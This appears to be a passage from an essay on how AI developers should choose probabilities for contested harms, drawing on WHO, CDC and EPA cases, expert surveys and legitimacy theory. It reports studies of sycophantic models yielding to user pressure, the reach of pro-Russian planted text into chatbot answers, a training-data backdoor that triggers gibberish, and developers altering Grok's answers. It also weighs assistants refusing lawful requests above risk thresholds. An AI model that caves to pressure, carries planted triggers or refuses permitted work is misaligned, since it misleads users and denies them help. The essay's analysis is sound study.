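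The World Health Organization (WHO) made the second kind of error during the COVID-19 pandemic. The dispute was over whether the virus spread mainly through larger droplets and contaminated surfaces, or also through tiny particles that float in the air. On 28 March 2020 the WHO stated on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Scientists were already warning that it was, including a network called Group 36. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, has described the network's efforts.

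According to Nogrady (2024), the WHO first publicly acknowledged the importance of airborne spread in October 2020 but did not add this to its official document on transmission until December 2021. Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022) dates the WHO's first use of the word "airborne" for the virus to 23 December 2021. Early official advice therefore focused more on washing hands, cleaning surfaces and keeping a distance than on masks and ventilation.

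When Soumya Swaminathan left her post as the WHO's chief scientist in November 2022, she said the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier on the evidence it had (The Independent). She pointed out that it had recommended masks and ventilation, but conceded that "we were not forcefully saying: 'This is an airborne virus.'" Asked why, she mentioned that her job had been brand new (Labroots, 2022). The WHO later spent two years reviewing how pathogens spread through the air. In its report, which POZ summarises, the WHO accepts that sick people exhale pathogens in tiny particles that stay suspended and that others inhale.

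May Chu, an epidemiologist, gave Nature a more general explanation. She thinks the WHO tends to be conservative in its recommendations because it wants to avoid publishing information that later proves wrong. But "not airborne" was also a claim that could prove wrong. This kind of caution protects whichever view an organisation already holds, even when the evidence for that view is weak.

Suppose a choir director asked an assistant in May 2020 to plan weekly indoor rehearsals, with clean chairs two metres apart. The plan has 10 units of benefit and adds 50 units of harm if the virus spreads through the air, so the expected harm outweighs the benefit if the probability of airborne spread is above 0.2. An assistant that turned the WHO's statement into a probability of 0.05 would have written the plan. One that gave the dissenting scientists a 0.25 chance of being right would have declined or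 suggested rehearsing outdoors.

Seeking internal consensus can also push estimates down, because members who disagree about a frightening possibility may agree to leave it out. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by the end of the century. The range excluded rapid future changes in ice-sheet flow because the panel thought the published research couldn't support a number. The IPCC disclosed the omission in its report, but anyone who copied only the range would have missed it.

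Slow correction makes official estimates too low for newly suspected harms, on which agencies have usually said nothing yet, and too high for harms they have already listed. The US National Toxicology Program listed saccharin as a likely human carcinogen in 1981 and removed it only in 2000, after researchers had found that it causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that doesn't apply to people. Before relying on an official position, a developer should therefore check when the body last reviewed the evidence and whether its recent public statements have moved ahead of its formal documents, as they did for about fourteen months on airborne spread.

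### Errors that all three sources share

These biases are related, which makes it harder for a developer to find them by looking for disagreements among the three sources. Specialists write the studies, and agencies read those studies and invite many of the same specialists to assess them. Developers then train models on the studies, the agencies' reports and the news coverage of both. Specialists also learn from official reports, and some now use models in their own work.

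In March 2020, a model trained on earlier medical writing would probably have learned that respiratory viruses spread mainly through droplets. Many infection-control specialists believed the same, and the WHO relied on their field's advice. A developer who consulted all three could have found that they agreed and become more confident in the same mistake. POZ reports that some researchers had pressed for recognition of airborne spread for more than a decade, so opposing evidence existed, but it came largely from outside the groups that wrote the guidance.

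The AI Impacts surveys show how the effect of a question's wording can spread in the same way. Journalists mostly reported 2047 rather than 2116, so the earlier date probably appears more often in a model's training data. If an official report also cites 2047, the model, the report and the survey appear to agree, even though the number comes from one survey question.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve this either. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* compared how the answers of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 changed with users' identities. The changes correlated at 0.81 on politicised facts and 0.68 on medical advice. The companies are in different countries, but their models had much the same bias, perhaps because they trained them on much of the same text.

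A developer can look for shared errors by tracing each probability back to its evidence. If a survey, an agency report and a model's answer all depend on the same two cohort studies, their agreement adds little to what those studies show. The developer can ask the surveyed specialists and the agency what they would conclude if one of the studies were wrong. The model's answer to that question is less reliable, because models told to ignore something they have learned tend to keep using it. It also helps to survey people outside the usual group of specialists, such as physicists who study aerosols, whom a survey in 2020 could have included.

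## Who can manipulate each source

People with a stake in a disputed harm may try to change a source's probability, and a small change is often enough. If the assistant's probability is 0.22 and the break-even credence is 0.2, a company that wants the assistant's help only has to lower the probability by a little over 0.02. How much this should worry a developer depends on who can change the probability, how much money or effort it takes, and how soon anyone else would notice.

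### Users who press a view

The easiest way to change a model's probability estimate is to argue with it. The start-up's founder can tell the assistant that social apps don't make teenagers depressed, and repeat the claim when it disagrees. That takes a minute, and in a private chat nobody else may ever find out. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give in to this kind of pressure.

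Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, studied when models give in to users. They asked eight recent models 200 questions, with reasoning modes switched off, and then had a scripted user push a particular answer three times. The user either only repeated the answer or added one of twelve tactics, such as claiming authority or expressing despair. The table covers conversations in which the model hadn't endorsed the user's answer at the start.

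| What the user pushed | Share of conversations in which the model endorsed it at the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 12 or 16 clues to refute | 48.0% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
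| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Plain repetition worked in 15.0% of conversations, about as often as emotional appeals (13.2%) and logical fallacies (12.9%). Training a model to recognise manipulative rhetoric would therefore probably not help much.

How hard the user's claim was to check mattered far more. Models often resisted by checking it, for example by quoting the clue that ruled out the user's answer. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle themselves and 35.5% when they couldn't. So when models gave in, most of the time they had no verified answer of their own and the user sounded sure.

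Contested harms are similarly hard to check. No single study refutes the claim that social apps are harmless, so a model would have to combine dozens of studies with different methods, and specialists who have done this still disagree. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason at length, neither gave in on any puzzle or equation. But those problems contain everything needed to solve them, unlike a dispute about depression, and they warn against assuming that reasoning helps on questions without a verifiable answer. The choice of model matters a lot on such questions. Two models never endorsed a made-up figure for an unmeasured quantity, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations.

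These figures count only outright endorsements. A model could also lower its credence from 0.35 to 0.15 while still disagreeing with the founder, which would change its decision if the break-even probability were 0.2. Asking for a number may even make a model easier to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found that models gave in sooner when they had to state their confidence. Models were least robust on medical questions, with an average robustness score of 18%, compared with about 44% for general knowledge. The models tested were older and mostly small, so current ones may hold out better.

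### When yielding is reasonable

A model that never changed its mind would also be useless, because some users know things it doesn't. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that when models yield, they are often learning from testimony, but to an exaggerated degree. They took questions that four frontier models could answer correctly, added a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim. The models deferred more to sources that seemed more reliable, as in *Who Endorsed It?*, and followed experts and reference works more often than the user. They also followed the user about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. If seeking the user's approval were the main cause, the models should have followed the user less often in private.

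Bayes' rule applies to a user's testimony as it does to an agency's finding. The founder would call his app harmless whether or not it was, so his word should leave a 0.35 probability of harm unchanged. Suppose an independent paediatrician is twice as likely to call such apps harmless if they are harmless as if they are harmful. Her word should lower the probability to 0.21, and repeating her opinion should not lower it further. But the founder can claim to be a paediatrician. Shapira and colleagues found that a user who merely reported what a lookup tool had returned moved most models nearly as much as the tool did.

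Making a model more resistant to suggestions can also make it worse at learning. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Instructions against sycophancy made the models less likely to adopt both kinds of suggestions.

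Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore scored models on whether they could tell the two apart. Simulated users pushed right answers in some conversations and wrong ones in others. If H is the share of conversations in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and F the share in which it concedes to one who is wrong, its discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

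where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that concedes 80% of the time to users who are right and 50% of the time to users who are wrong scores 0.84. If an instruction lowers those figures to 50% and 20%, the model gives in less but still scores 0.84.

Basta and colleagues instructed seven models to revise an answer only on evidence they could verify. The instruction mostly changed how readily the models conceded, and it improved discrimination for only one. Citations that a model couldn't look up made five models more likely to concede and four worse at discriminating. This is a particular problem for contested harms, where both sides can cite real studies and a user can easily invent another.

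### Text planted for models to read

An interested party can also publish text online and hope that models are trained on it or find it when they search. This takes more work than arguing in a chat, but it could affect every user. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots and that they repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. The network published millions of articles a year, although few people read them.

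Later that year, researchers reported a much lower rate, around 5%, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. NewsGuard had built its questions around the network's own false claims, which probably explains much of the difference. The researchers suggested that chatbots used the network mainly when reputable sites had published little on the topic. Planted text is therefore a bigger danger for narrow disputes, such as whether one new app feature harms sleep, than for heavily studied subjects such as smoking.

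Text planted in training data is harder to find. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. They also found that larger models, trained on far more text, didn't need more of these documents, so a developer can't count on the volume of training text to dilute an attack. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could change the probability a model gives to a harm, because producing gibberish in response to a phrase is very different from rating an app as harmless.

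### Developers who change the answer

A developer can change its model's stance directly, and xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-documented case. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The company said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing its prompts.

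In July xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok posted praise of Hitler. The company deleted posts and apologised, blaming an update that for 16 hours had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

In a less publicised change that month, Musk altered how Grok ranked two disputed harms, without any new evidence about either. According to a *New York Times* analysis, a user had asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates.

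People noticed these changes within hours or days because Grok answers in public and its replies were bizarre or Musk had announced the fix. Few would notice a change that lowered every probability of harm from social media by 0.05. xAI would have a motive for such a change, since it had bought X in March 2025. And if a company makes the change through training instead of a prompt, there is no instruction for it to publish or for outsiders to find. (Laws that tell developers what their models must say raise a separate question about legitimacy.)

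### Recruited experts and manufactured doubt

One way to manipulate an expert survey is to change who answers it. Suppose a team invites 1,000 specialists, and the 150 who respond give the harm an average probability of 0.30. An industry group then sends one email to its allies on the list, and 50 people who put the probability at 0.05 also respond. The average falls to about 0.24, so an assistant with a break-even credence of 0.25 now helps, even though every respondent is a real specialist giving an honest answer.

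Petition organisers can claim expert support without running a survey. More than 31,000 Americans have signed the Oregon Petition, first circulated in 1998, which states that there is no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will catastrophically disrupt the climate. Its organisers accepted anyone with a degree in a broad range of technical fields, including medicine and engineering, and listed only 39 signatories under climatology. Millions of Americans hold such degrees, so well under 1% of those eligible have signed. A petition counts people who agree but not people who saw it and declined, so an assistant can't turn the total into a probability.

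The most effective campaigns have influenced what specialists read. In January 1954, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, claiming that authorities didn't agree on the cause of lung cancer and promising to pay for research. Much of the research they funded was competent work on other causes of disease, which helped make the cause of lung cancer still seem uncertain. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that doubt was the industry's product. Most of the industry's internal documents didn't become public until the 1990s.

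Influence can also be cheap. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, agreed to pay Harvard researchers $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 money) for a review of diet and heart disease. The review played down the evidence against sugar and blamed fat. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1967 without mentioning the payment, which Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz revealed in 2016. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, two historians of public health, replied in 2018 that such funding was normal at the time and that the researchers already held these views. If so, the foundation paid to get a larger audience for people who already agreed with it, and that is harder to detect than a bribe.

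Automated answers are a newer threat to surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to catch bots. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. A survey that sends personal links to named specialists is much better protected. But an invited specialist can still have a chatbot fill in the form, and the developer would then be paying for a chatbot's opinion and treating it as an expert's.

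Manipulating a source becomes more worthwhile once assistants act on it. At present, a company that shifts a survey on teenage depression from 0.26 to 0.24 gains almost nothing, since journalists would report either figure as about a quarter. If millions of people use an assistant that stops helping above a break-even probability of 0.25, the same shift changes its answer to every borderline request. A psychologist who knows this, and who wants assistants to stop helping apps linked to teenage depression, has a reason to answer 0.95 even if she believes the probability is 0.6. Because the question may never resolve, she may never be scored on her answer. A survey's record from before anyone acted on it may therefore overstate its later reliability.

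### Lobbying and political direction

Companies have long tried to influence official bodies through the evidence those bodies read. Regulators and other authors relied for years on a review published in 2000 that found glyphosate safe. Emails released in court in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without credit, and the journal retracted it in 2025.

Governments can act more directly, by ordering an agency to change its position. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on its web page about vaccines and autism, as quoted by Fox News, that studies had shown no link. In November 2025 the CDC replaced this with a statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based because studies haven't ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. POZ reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-time critic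 of vaccines, personally ordered the change, and that nobody asked the CDC's developmental-disability group for input.

In *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC officially justified the change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. It alleged that health agencies had used the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy, and it announced a new assessment of the causes of autism. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed, with an asterisk. Kennedy had promised Senator Bill Cassidy to keep it.

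Experts quoted in Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* condemned the change to the website that same week. KFF Health News reports that more than 25 large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. In the same report, autism researcher David Mandell pointed out that science can't prove a negative. Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) reports that the WHO restated in December that vaccines don't cause autism.

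The CDC changed the page again in July 2026. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website on vaccines* (Owermohle, 2026) reports that the administration did this to win Cassidy's support for its nominee to run the agency. The new text says that scientists haven't identified the root causes of autism. But *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the page still says the claim that vaccines don't cause autism is not evidence-based. In August, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's research effort had still produced no evidence of a link. The page is a public statement, not a regulation, so it doesn't bind anyone. Critics can ask the health department to correct it under the same Data Quality Act, but no court appears to have ruled on the wording.

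An assistant could easily misread the CDC's phrase "not ruled out", which fits any probability above zero, including one in a million. Suppose a clinic wants reminder messages for measles vaccinations, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 200 if the vaccine causes autism. The break-even probability is then 0.05. An assistant that read the phrase as 0.1 would refuse, although the studies support a probability close to zero.

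Another danger is that an agency can withdraw a finding of harm on mainly legal grounds, as the EPA did on 12 February 2026. It repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the vehicle emission limits based on that finding. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency's main argument was that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise vehicle standards whose purpose is to address global climate change. An EPA spokesperson quoted by Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, said the agency was following the law as written.

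The EPA's earlier proposal had also drawn on a report by five scientists sceptical of mainstream climate research. In a court motion quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, the challengers say that the EPA claims not to rely on that report in the final rule and substitutes a new analysis of why limiting vehicle emissions would be futile. The US National Academies had reviewed the science in September 2025 and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger.

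The repeal is still in force. Health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states joined a second challenge in March. A further suit, reported in June, concerns the agency's procedure (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people pursue their case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). The EPA has also proposed extending its reasoning to power plants, with comments due by 2 November (National Law Review, 2026, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules, Punts Questions of Broader Authority*).

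The EPA's repeal of its finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous rested on a legal argument about the agency's powers. That argument isn't evidence about whether emissions do harm, so the repeal shouldn't change an assistant's probability. But an assistant that only checked whether the EPA currently lists greenhouse gases as dangerous would have changed its answer when the repeal took effect.

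In both cases an administration easily changed an official position, and journalists noticed almost at once. Reversing such a change takes much longer. Unlike these changes, the sugar industry's payment went unnoticed for decades.

### Comparing the defences

If a developer sets the probability for each disputed mechanism before any conversation starts, so that it doesn't vary with the user's identity, this also protects it from users who press a view. Indirect evidence suggests that models would stick to these probabilities. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that readily gave up correct answers in the first experiment. Models may similarly hold to a number from their developer better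 than to a view they have to defend, though nobody seems to have tested this with probabilities.

The drawback is that a user with an important new study can't change the probability either. The assistant could discuss the study, forward it for review and keep using the old probability until the developer has checked the study. Planted text can still affect the probability when the developer first estimates it, so the developer should repeat the search without the least established sites and see whether the estimate changes.

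Fixing the number doesn't prevent manipulation by the developer, who chooses it. Publishing each estimate with its date, evidence and a log of revisions would at least make tampering visible. After xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, outsiders could read the July instruction, but that didn't prevent the posts that followed.

A survey team can preregister its plan by publishing the invitation list or the rule behind it, the questions, the closing date and the pooling method before anyone answers. The team then can't drop inconvenient respondents or switch from the mean to the median after seeing the results. Outsiders can still mobilise allies on the list, but the team can limit this by following up with randomly chosen non-respondents and by reporting how many extra answers would have changed the decision. In the example above, about 38 extra respondents answering 0.05 would have brought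 the average down to 0.25.

Dated archives help developers judge changes in what official bodies say. Pharmacy Times cites a copy of the CDC's autism page from 30 December 2024, preserved on an independent site. A developer who has both versions can ask whether the agency changed its position because of new studies and whether its own specialists took part. Neither was true of the November change, so the developer could reasonably keep using the earlier finding. Always preferring the older version would be a mistake, because in 2021 it would have meant keeping the WHO's claim that COVID-19 wasn't airborne.

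Courts sometimes order agencies to restore deleted material. Engadget's *Court orders the CDC and FDA to restore deleted web pages* describes a temporary order of February 2025 that made the two health agencies put back pages they had removed under a presidential order on gender. The doctors who sued had complained that the agencies gave no notice. In such a lawsuit, a judge can have a page restored without deciding whether its contents are true.

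A developer can also consult agencies in several countries, and one government will find it harder to manipulate the median of their estimates than the mean. Suppose five agencies' findings on a vaccine translate into probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, and a government then forces one of the agencies at 0.01 to adopt a position that translates into 0.30. The mean rises from 0.014 to 0.072, but the median rises only from 0.01 to 0.02. At a break-even credence of 0.05, the assistant would change its decision if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

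Comparing regulators from several countries works well against manipulation by a single government, which can't give orders to the other countries' regulators. It works less well against an international industry, because a manufacturer can lobby every government and submit the same unpublished tests to each regulator.

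## Legitimacy: whose probability should govern

Even if a developer found a source that nobody had manipulated, with the best record on every question that can be scored, people who dispute a harm could still ask why that source's probability should decide what an assistant does for them.

### Accuracy and standing

A neighbour who knows more about nutrition than you may be right that you should eat less cheese, but that doesn't entitle him to lock your fridge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund suggested a reply to experts who claim the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A source has legitimacy, or standing, if people have reason to go along with its verdict even when they think it is wrong. Courts and elections have this standing for most people who lose in them.

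Standing is especially useful in disputes about harm because the two sides usually also disagree about who is accurate. The start-up trusts the sceptical researchers and a parents' group trusts the worried ones, so telling either side that the assistant uses the most accurate source won't end the argument.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone can have authority over you if following them would lead you to act better, by the reasons that already apply to you, than deciding for yourself. This resembles the test that Dorst and colleagues proposed for deferring to an adviser, and it could allow a well-calibrated model to govern. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. Nobody has a track record on contested harms, so it is also hard to show the start-up that it would do better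 by following the model.

### The argument from democratic authority

The case for official positions doesn't depend on their being the most accurate. It runs as follows:

1. An assistant that declines a request because of a contested harm exercises power over someone who may reasonably deny that the harm exists.
2. Power over people who reasonably disagree needs a justification that all of them can accept.
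3. A company's own view of a disputed fact can't provide that justification. A public body's finding can, because elected legislatures create such bodies and can overrule them.
4. So the assistant should take its probability from official positions.

The demand for a justification that everyone can accept comes from John Rawls, who called it public reason in *Political Liberalism* (1993). For example, an official can cite accident statistics to justify banning motorcycles, but she shouldn't cite her religion's condemnation of them, since citizens of other faiths have no reason to accept it.

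Most citizens can't check the statistics themselves. Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) argues that people with an ordinary education and internet access can still judge which scientists to trust. They can look at the scientists' qualifications, their conflicts of interest, whether they answer criticism, and how far the trustworthy ones agree. If she is right, a government that relies on scientists can justify its decisions to people who couldn't have done the research.

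Declining a request is a weak form of power if the user has alternatives. A bookshop that won't stock a diet book owes nobody a public justification. Rawls applied public reason mainly to officials, judges and candidates deciding fundamental political questions. Extending public reason to an AI company is more plausible if most people depend on a few assistants for much of their work.

Public reason also gives official findings only limited support. Rawls allowed appeals to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". The science of a contested harm is usually controversial, so neither IARC's verdict on glyphosate nor the EPA's would clearly qualify. Anderson's criteria for trusting scientists apply whether or not the scientists work for a government. A citizen who applied them to the CDC's 2025 change of position on vaccines and autism would trust the outside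 researchers over the agency.

The most serious problem is that authority over what people may do doesn't obviously extend to what is true. A legislature can set a speed limit of 50, and drivers should obey it, but the vote doesn't make 50 a safe speed. Someone can obey a ban on a weedkiller and still believe the weedkiller is harmless. An agency's scientists may give him a reason to change his mind, but that reason comes from their evidence and skill, not from the election that put their minister in office.

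Defenders of official positions can reply that the law often settles a fact for practical purposes only. A court may declare a man dead after he has been missing for seven years, so that his wife can remarry, without requiring anyone to believe he is dead. An assistant could likewise use an official probability to decide whether to help, without believing it. This is a good reply for decisions, but it doesn't help a user who asks how likely the harm is, because that user wants an estimate to believe.

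Even for decisions, democratic authority may not support using a probability at all. Americans can legally buy and spray glyphosate. A developer respecting that decision could reasonably conclude that its assistant should write the landscaping firm's schedule, whatever the probability of lymphoma. Legality doesn't oblige anyone to help, but it suggests that lawmakers weren't asking for a refusal. The figure in a developer's conversion table has a weaker mandate than the law because no public body adopted it.

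The developer must also choose which government to follow. Following the user's government works well for rules such as which side of the road to drive on, but for a cancer risk it could mean giving a farmer in Lyon and a farmer in Kansas different probabilities for the same product at the same dose. Using the median of several regulators would avoid that, but the probability given to the farmer in Kansas would then depend partly on regulators that farmer has no vote over, such as Japan's. The argument from democratic accountability doesn't support the positions of an undemocratic government, although its scientists may still be worth listening to.

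Speaking only for himself in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for Claude, said he wants much more democratic oversight of such documents. But he argued that even full American control wouldn't be enough, because the documents affect people all over the world.

Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, suggest international human rights as a foundation that people in many countries could accept. They regret that Anthropic's current constitution for Claude never uses the term, although the previous version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Human rights could help a developer decide whose interests to protect and how much a given injury matters, but they provide no evidence about whether an app makes teenagers depressed.

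### One judgement for a million people

The main objection to a model's own credence is that one company's system applies it to a very large number of people. Suppose a million people want help with a request whose break-even credence is 0.3. If they go to human advisers, 40% of whom put the probability of harm above 0.3, 400,000 of them meet a refusal at first. But someone who asks three advisers at random has only about a 6% chance of three refusals. If all million people ask one assistant that uses 0.35, they all meet a refusal, and asking again doesn't help. (The variety among human advisers has a cost when the harm is real, because people can shop around for dangerous help too.)

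Carlsmith compares a model's refusals to a boycott, whose power grows with the share of labour withdrawn. If AI systems did nearly all the work in an economy, their refusals alone could shut down institutions. Users can switch to a competitor, but he counts only three or four leading companies. Very few people write the documents that shape these models, and none of them were elected. A user who disagrees with a model's probability usually has nobody to appeal to.

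The way a developer writes its instructions also determines who holds this power. Mor and colleagues borrow legal theory's distinction between rules, which give power to the people who write them, and standards, which give more of it to whoever applies them. For example, "Use 0.35 for this mechanism" is a rule, while "Give appropriate weight to the probability of harm" is a standard that leaves the model to choose the number in each conversation, where outsiders can't see the pattern in its choices.

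Supporters of using the model's own credence can reply that deferring to an outside source is also the company's choice. A developer that follows IARC on glyphosate instead of the EPA has made a decision that affects every user, and so has one that translates "probably carcinogenic" into 0.6. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* makes a similar point about accuracy in general, arguing that a model has no natural state before its developers' design decisions. So the objection from scale applies to every source. Still, a developer that commits to an agency's findings in advance gives up some control, since it can't change them when they become inconvenient.

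A company can also make its own estimate accountable. Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to pay for and many patients rejected their authority to do so. They proposed four conditions for a legitimate decision. The insurer should publish the decision and its reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, hear appeals and revise the decision in light of new arguments, and accept some enforcement of these three conditions.

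A developer could do the same with a probability of 0.35 for teenage depression. It would publish the number and the studies behind it, leave its own revenue out of the reasoning, answer challenges by a set date, and let an outside auditor check that the assistant uses 0.35. A published number would be easier to check than an instruction to be reasonable, but developers haven't gone this far. Carlsmith hopes that publishing a constitution and every change to it will let the public protest against abuses, but he concedes that a company could hide a change or ignore the protests. He also admits that readers can't predict what Claude will do from much of the current text.

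These conditions would give people reason to tolerate a company's probability, but would not give them the equal say that voters have. A legislature that passes a law on the same question has a much better claim than the company to decide what the assistant may do.

### Rule by experts

Using expert surveys avoids giving the decision to one company or one minister, but nobody elected the specialists either. Estlund objects to "epistocracy", his term for rule by the knowledgeable, partly because educated people may share biases from their social position that could do more harm than their education does good. The toxicologists in a survey on glyphosate probably know far more about tumours than a landscaper does, but they are also unlikely to lose their jobs if assistants stop helping landscaping firms.

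The usual defence is Richard Jeffrey's division of labour, in which experts report a probability and other people decide what to do with it. On this view, the power lies with whoever sets the threshold for declining a request. The separation isn't perfect, as Heather Douglas's example of borderline tumours showed, but it means that a developer can't present a refusal as the experts' decision.

A survey can gain some legitimacy if the opposing sides agree to it before they know the result. The start-up's trade association and the parents' group could jointly choose which disciplines to survey, how to word the questions and how to pool the answers. The losing side would then have a reason to accept the number, much as a company that agreed to arbitration has a reason to accept the ruling. That reason applies fully only to the groups that took part, and is weaker for people who merely belong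 to the same industry or also have children.

A developer could also ask a randomly selected panel of citizens to hear the specialists and set the threshold. Carlsmith thinks elected governments express what the public wants much better than focus groups or selected experts do. But legislatures will never vote on most narrow disputes about harm, so the realistic alternative to a panel is usually the developer's own staff.

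### What governments require

Some governments already claim some authority over what models assert. In the United States, the main instrument is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July. It directs federal agency heads to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

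The order binds agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers, but it states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A government needs less justification to choose what it buys than to decide what everyone may hear, though a large enough customer's purchases can also influence what everyone hears.

For a contested harm, the truth-seeking principle mainly requires the model to admit that the evidence conflicts. It doesn't specify a probability or a source for one. But officials could use the principle to press their own view of which information is reliable. An agency that thinks studies haven't ruled out a link between vaccines and autism might object to a model that gives the link a probability near zero. No agency appears to have used the principle this way so far.

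*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, required them to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and tests, and must give users a way to report violations. Agencies may ask to see the system prompts that govern how a model responds to contradictory information. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless the director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

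The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has gone through three versions of a contract clause this year:

- The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required truthful answers and also barred a system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". An assistant could have told an official that a harm had a 0.6 probability, but couldn't have declined a lawful task for that reason.
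- The June draft dropped the ban on refusals, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. But contractors now had to "ensure" compliance with the two principles, where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts.
- The version GSA issued in October asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers and drops the ban on partisan judgements. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

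The October clause takes effect on 19 October 2026 and, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, overrides conflicting terms of service. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, who objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. For example, officials might disagree about whether a warning about pesticides is science or activism.

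In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement suggesting that companies may be illegally deceiving consumers if they distort a model's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the agency assumes consumers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. Honest mistakes wouldn't count as deception. But a developer might be at legal risk if it secretly replaced its model's probability of 0.35 with another agency's 0.60 out of respect for that agency's authority. Disclosing this practice would reduce the risk.

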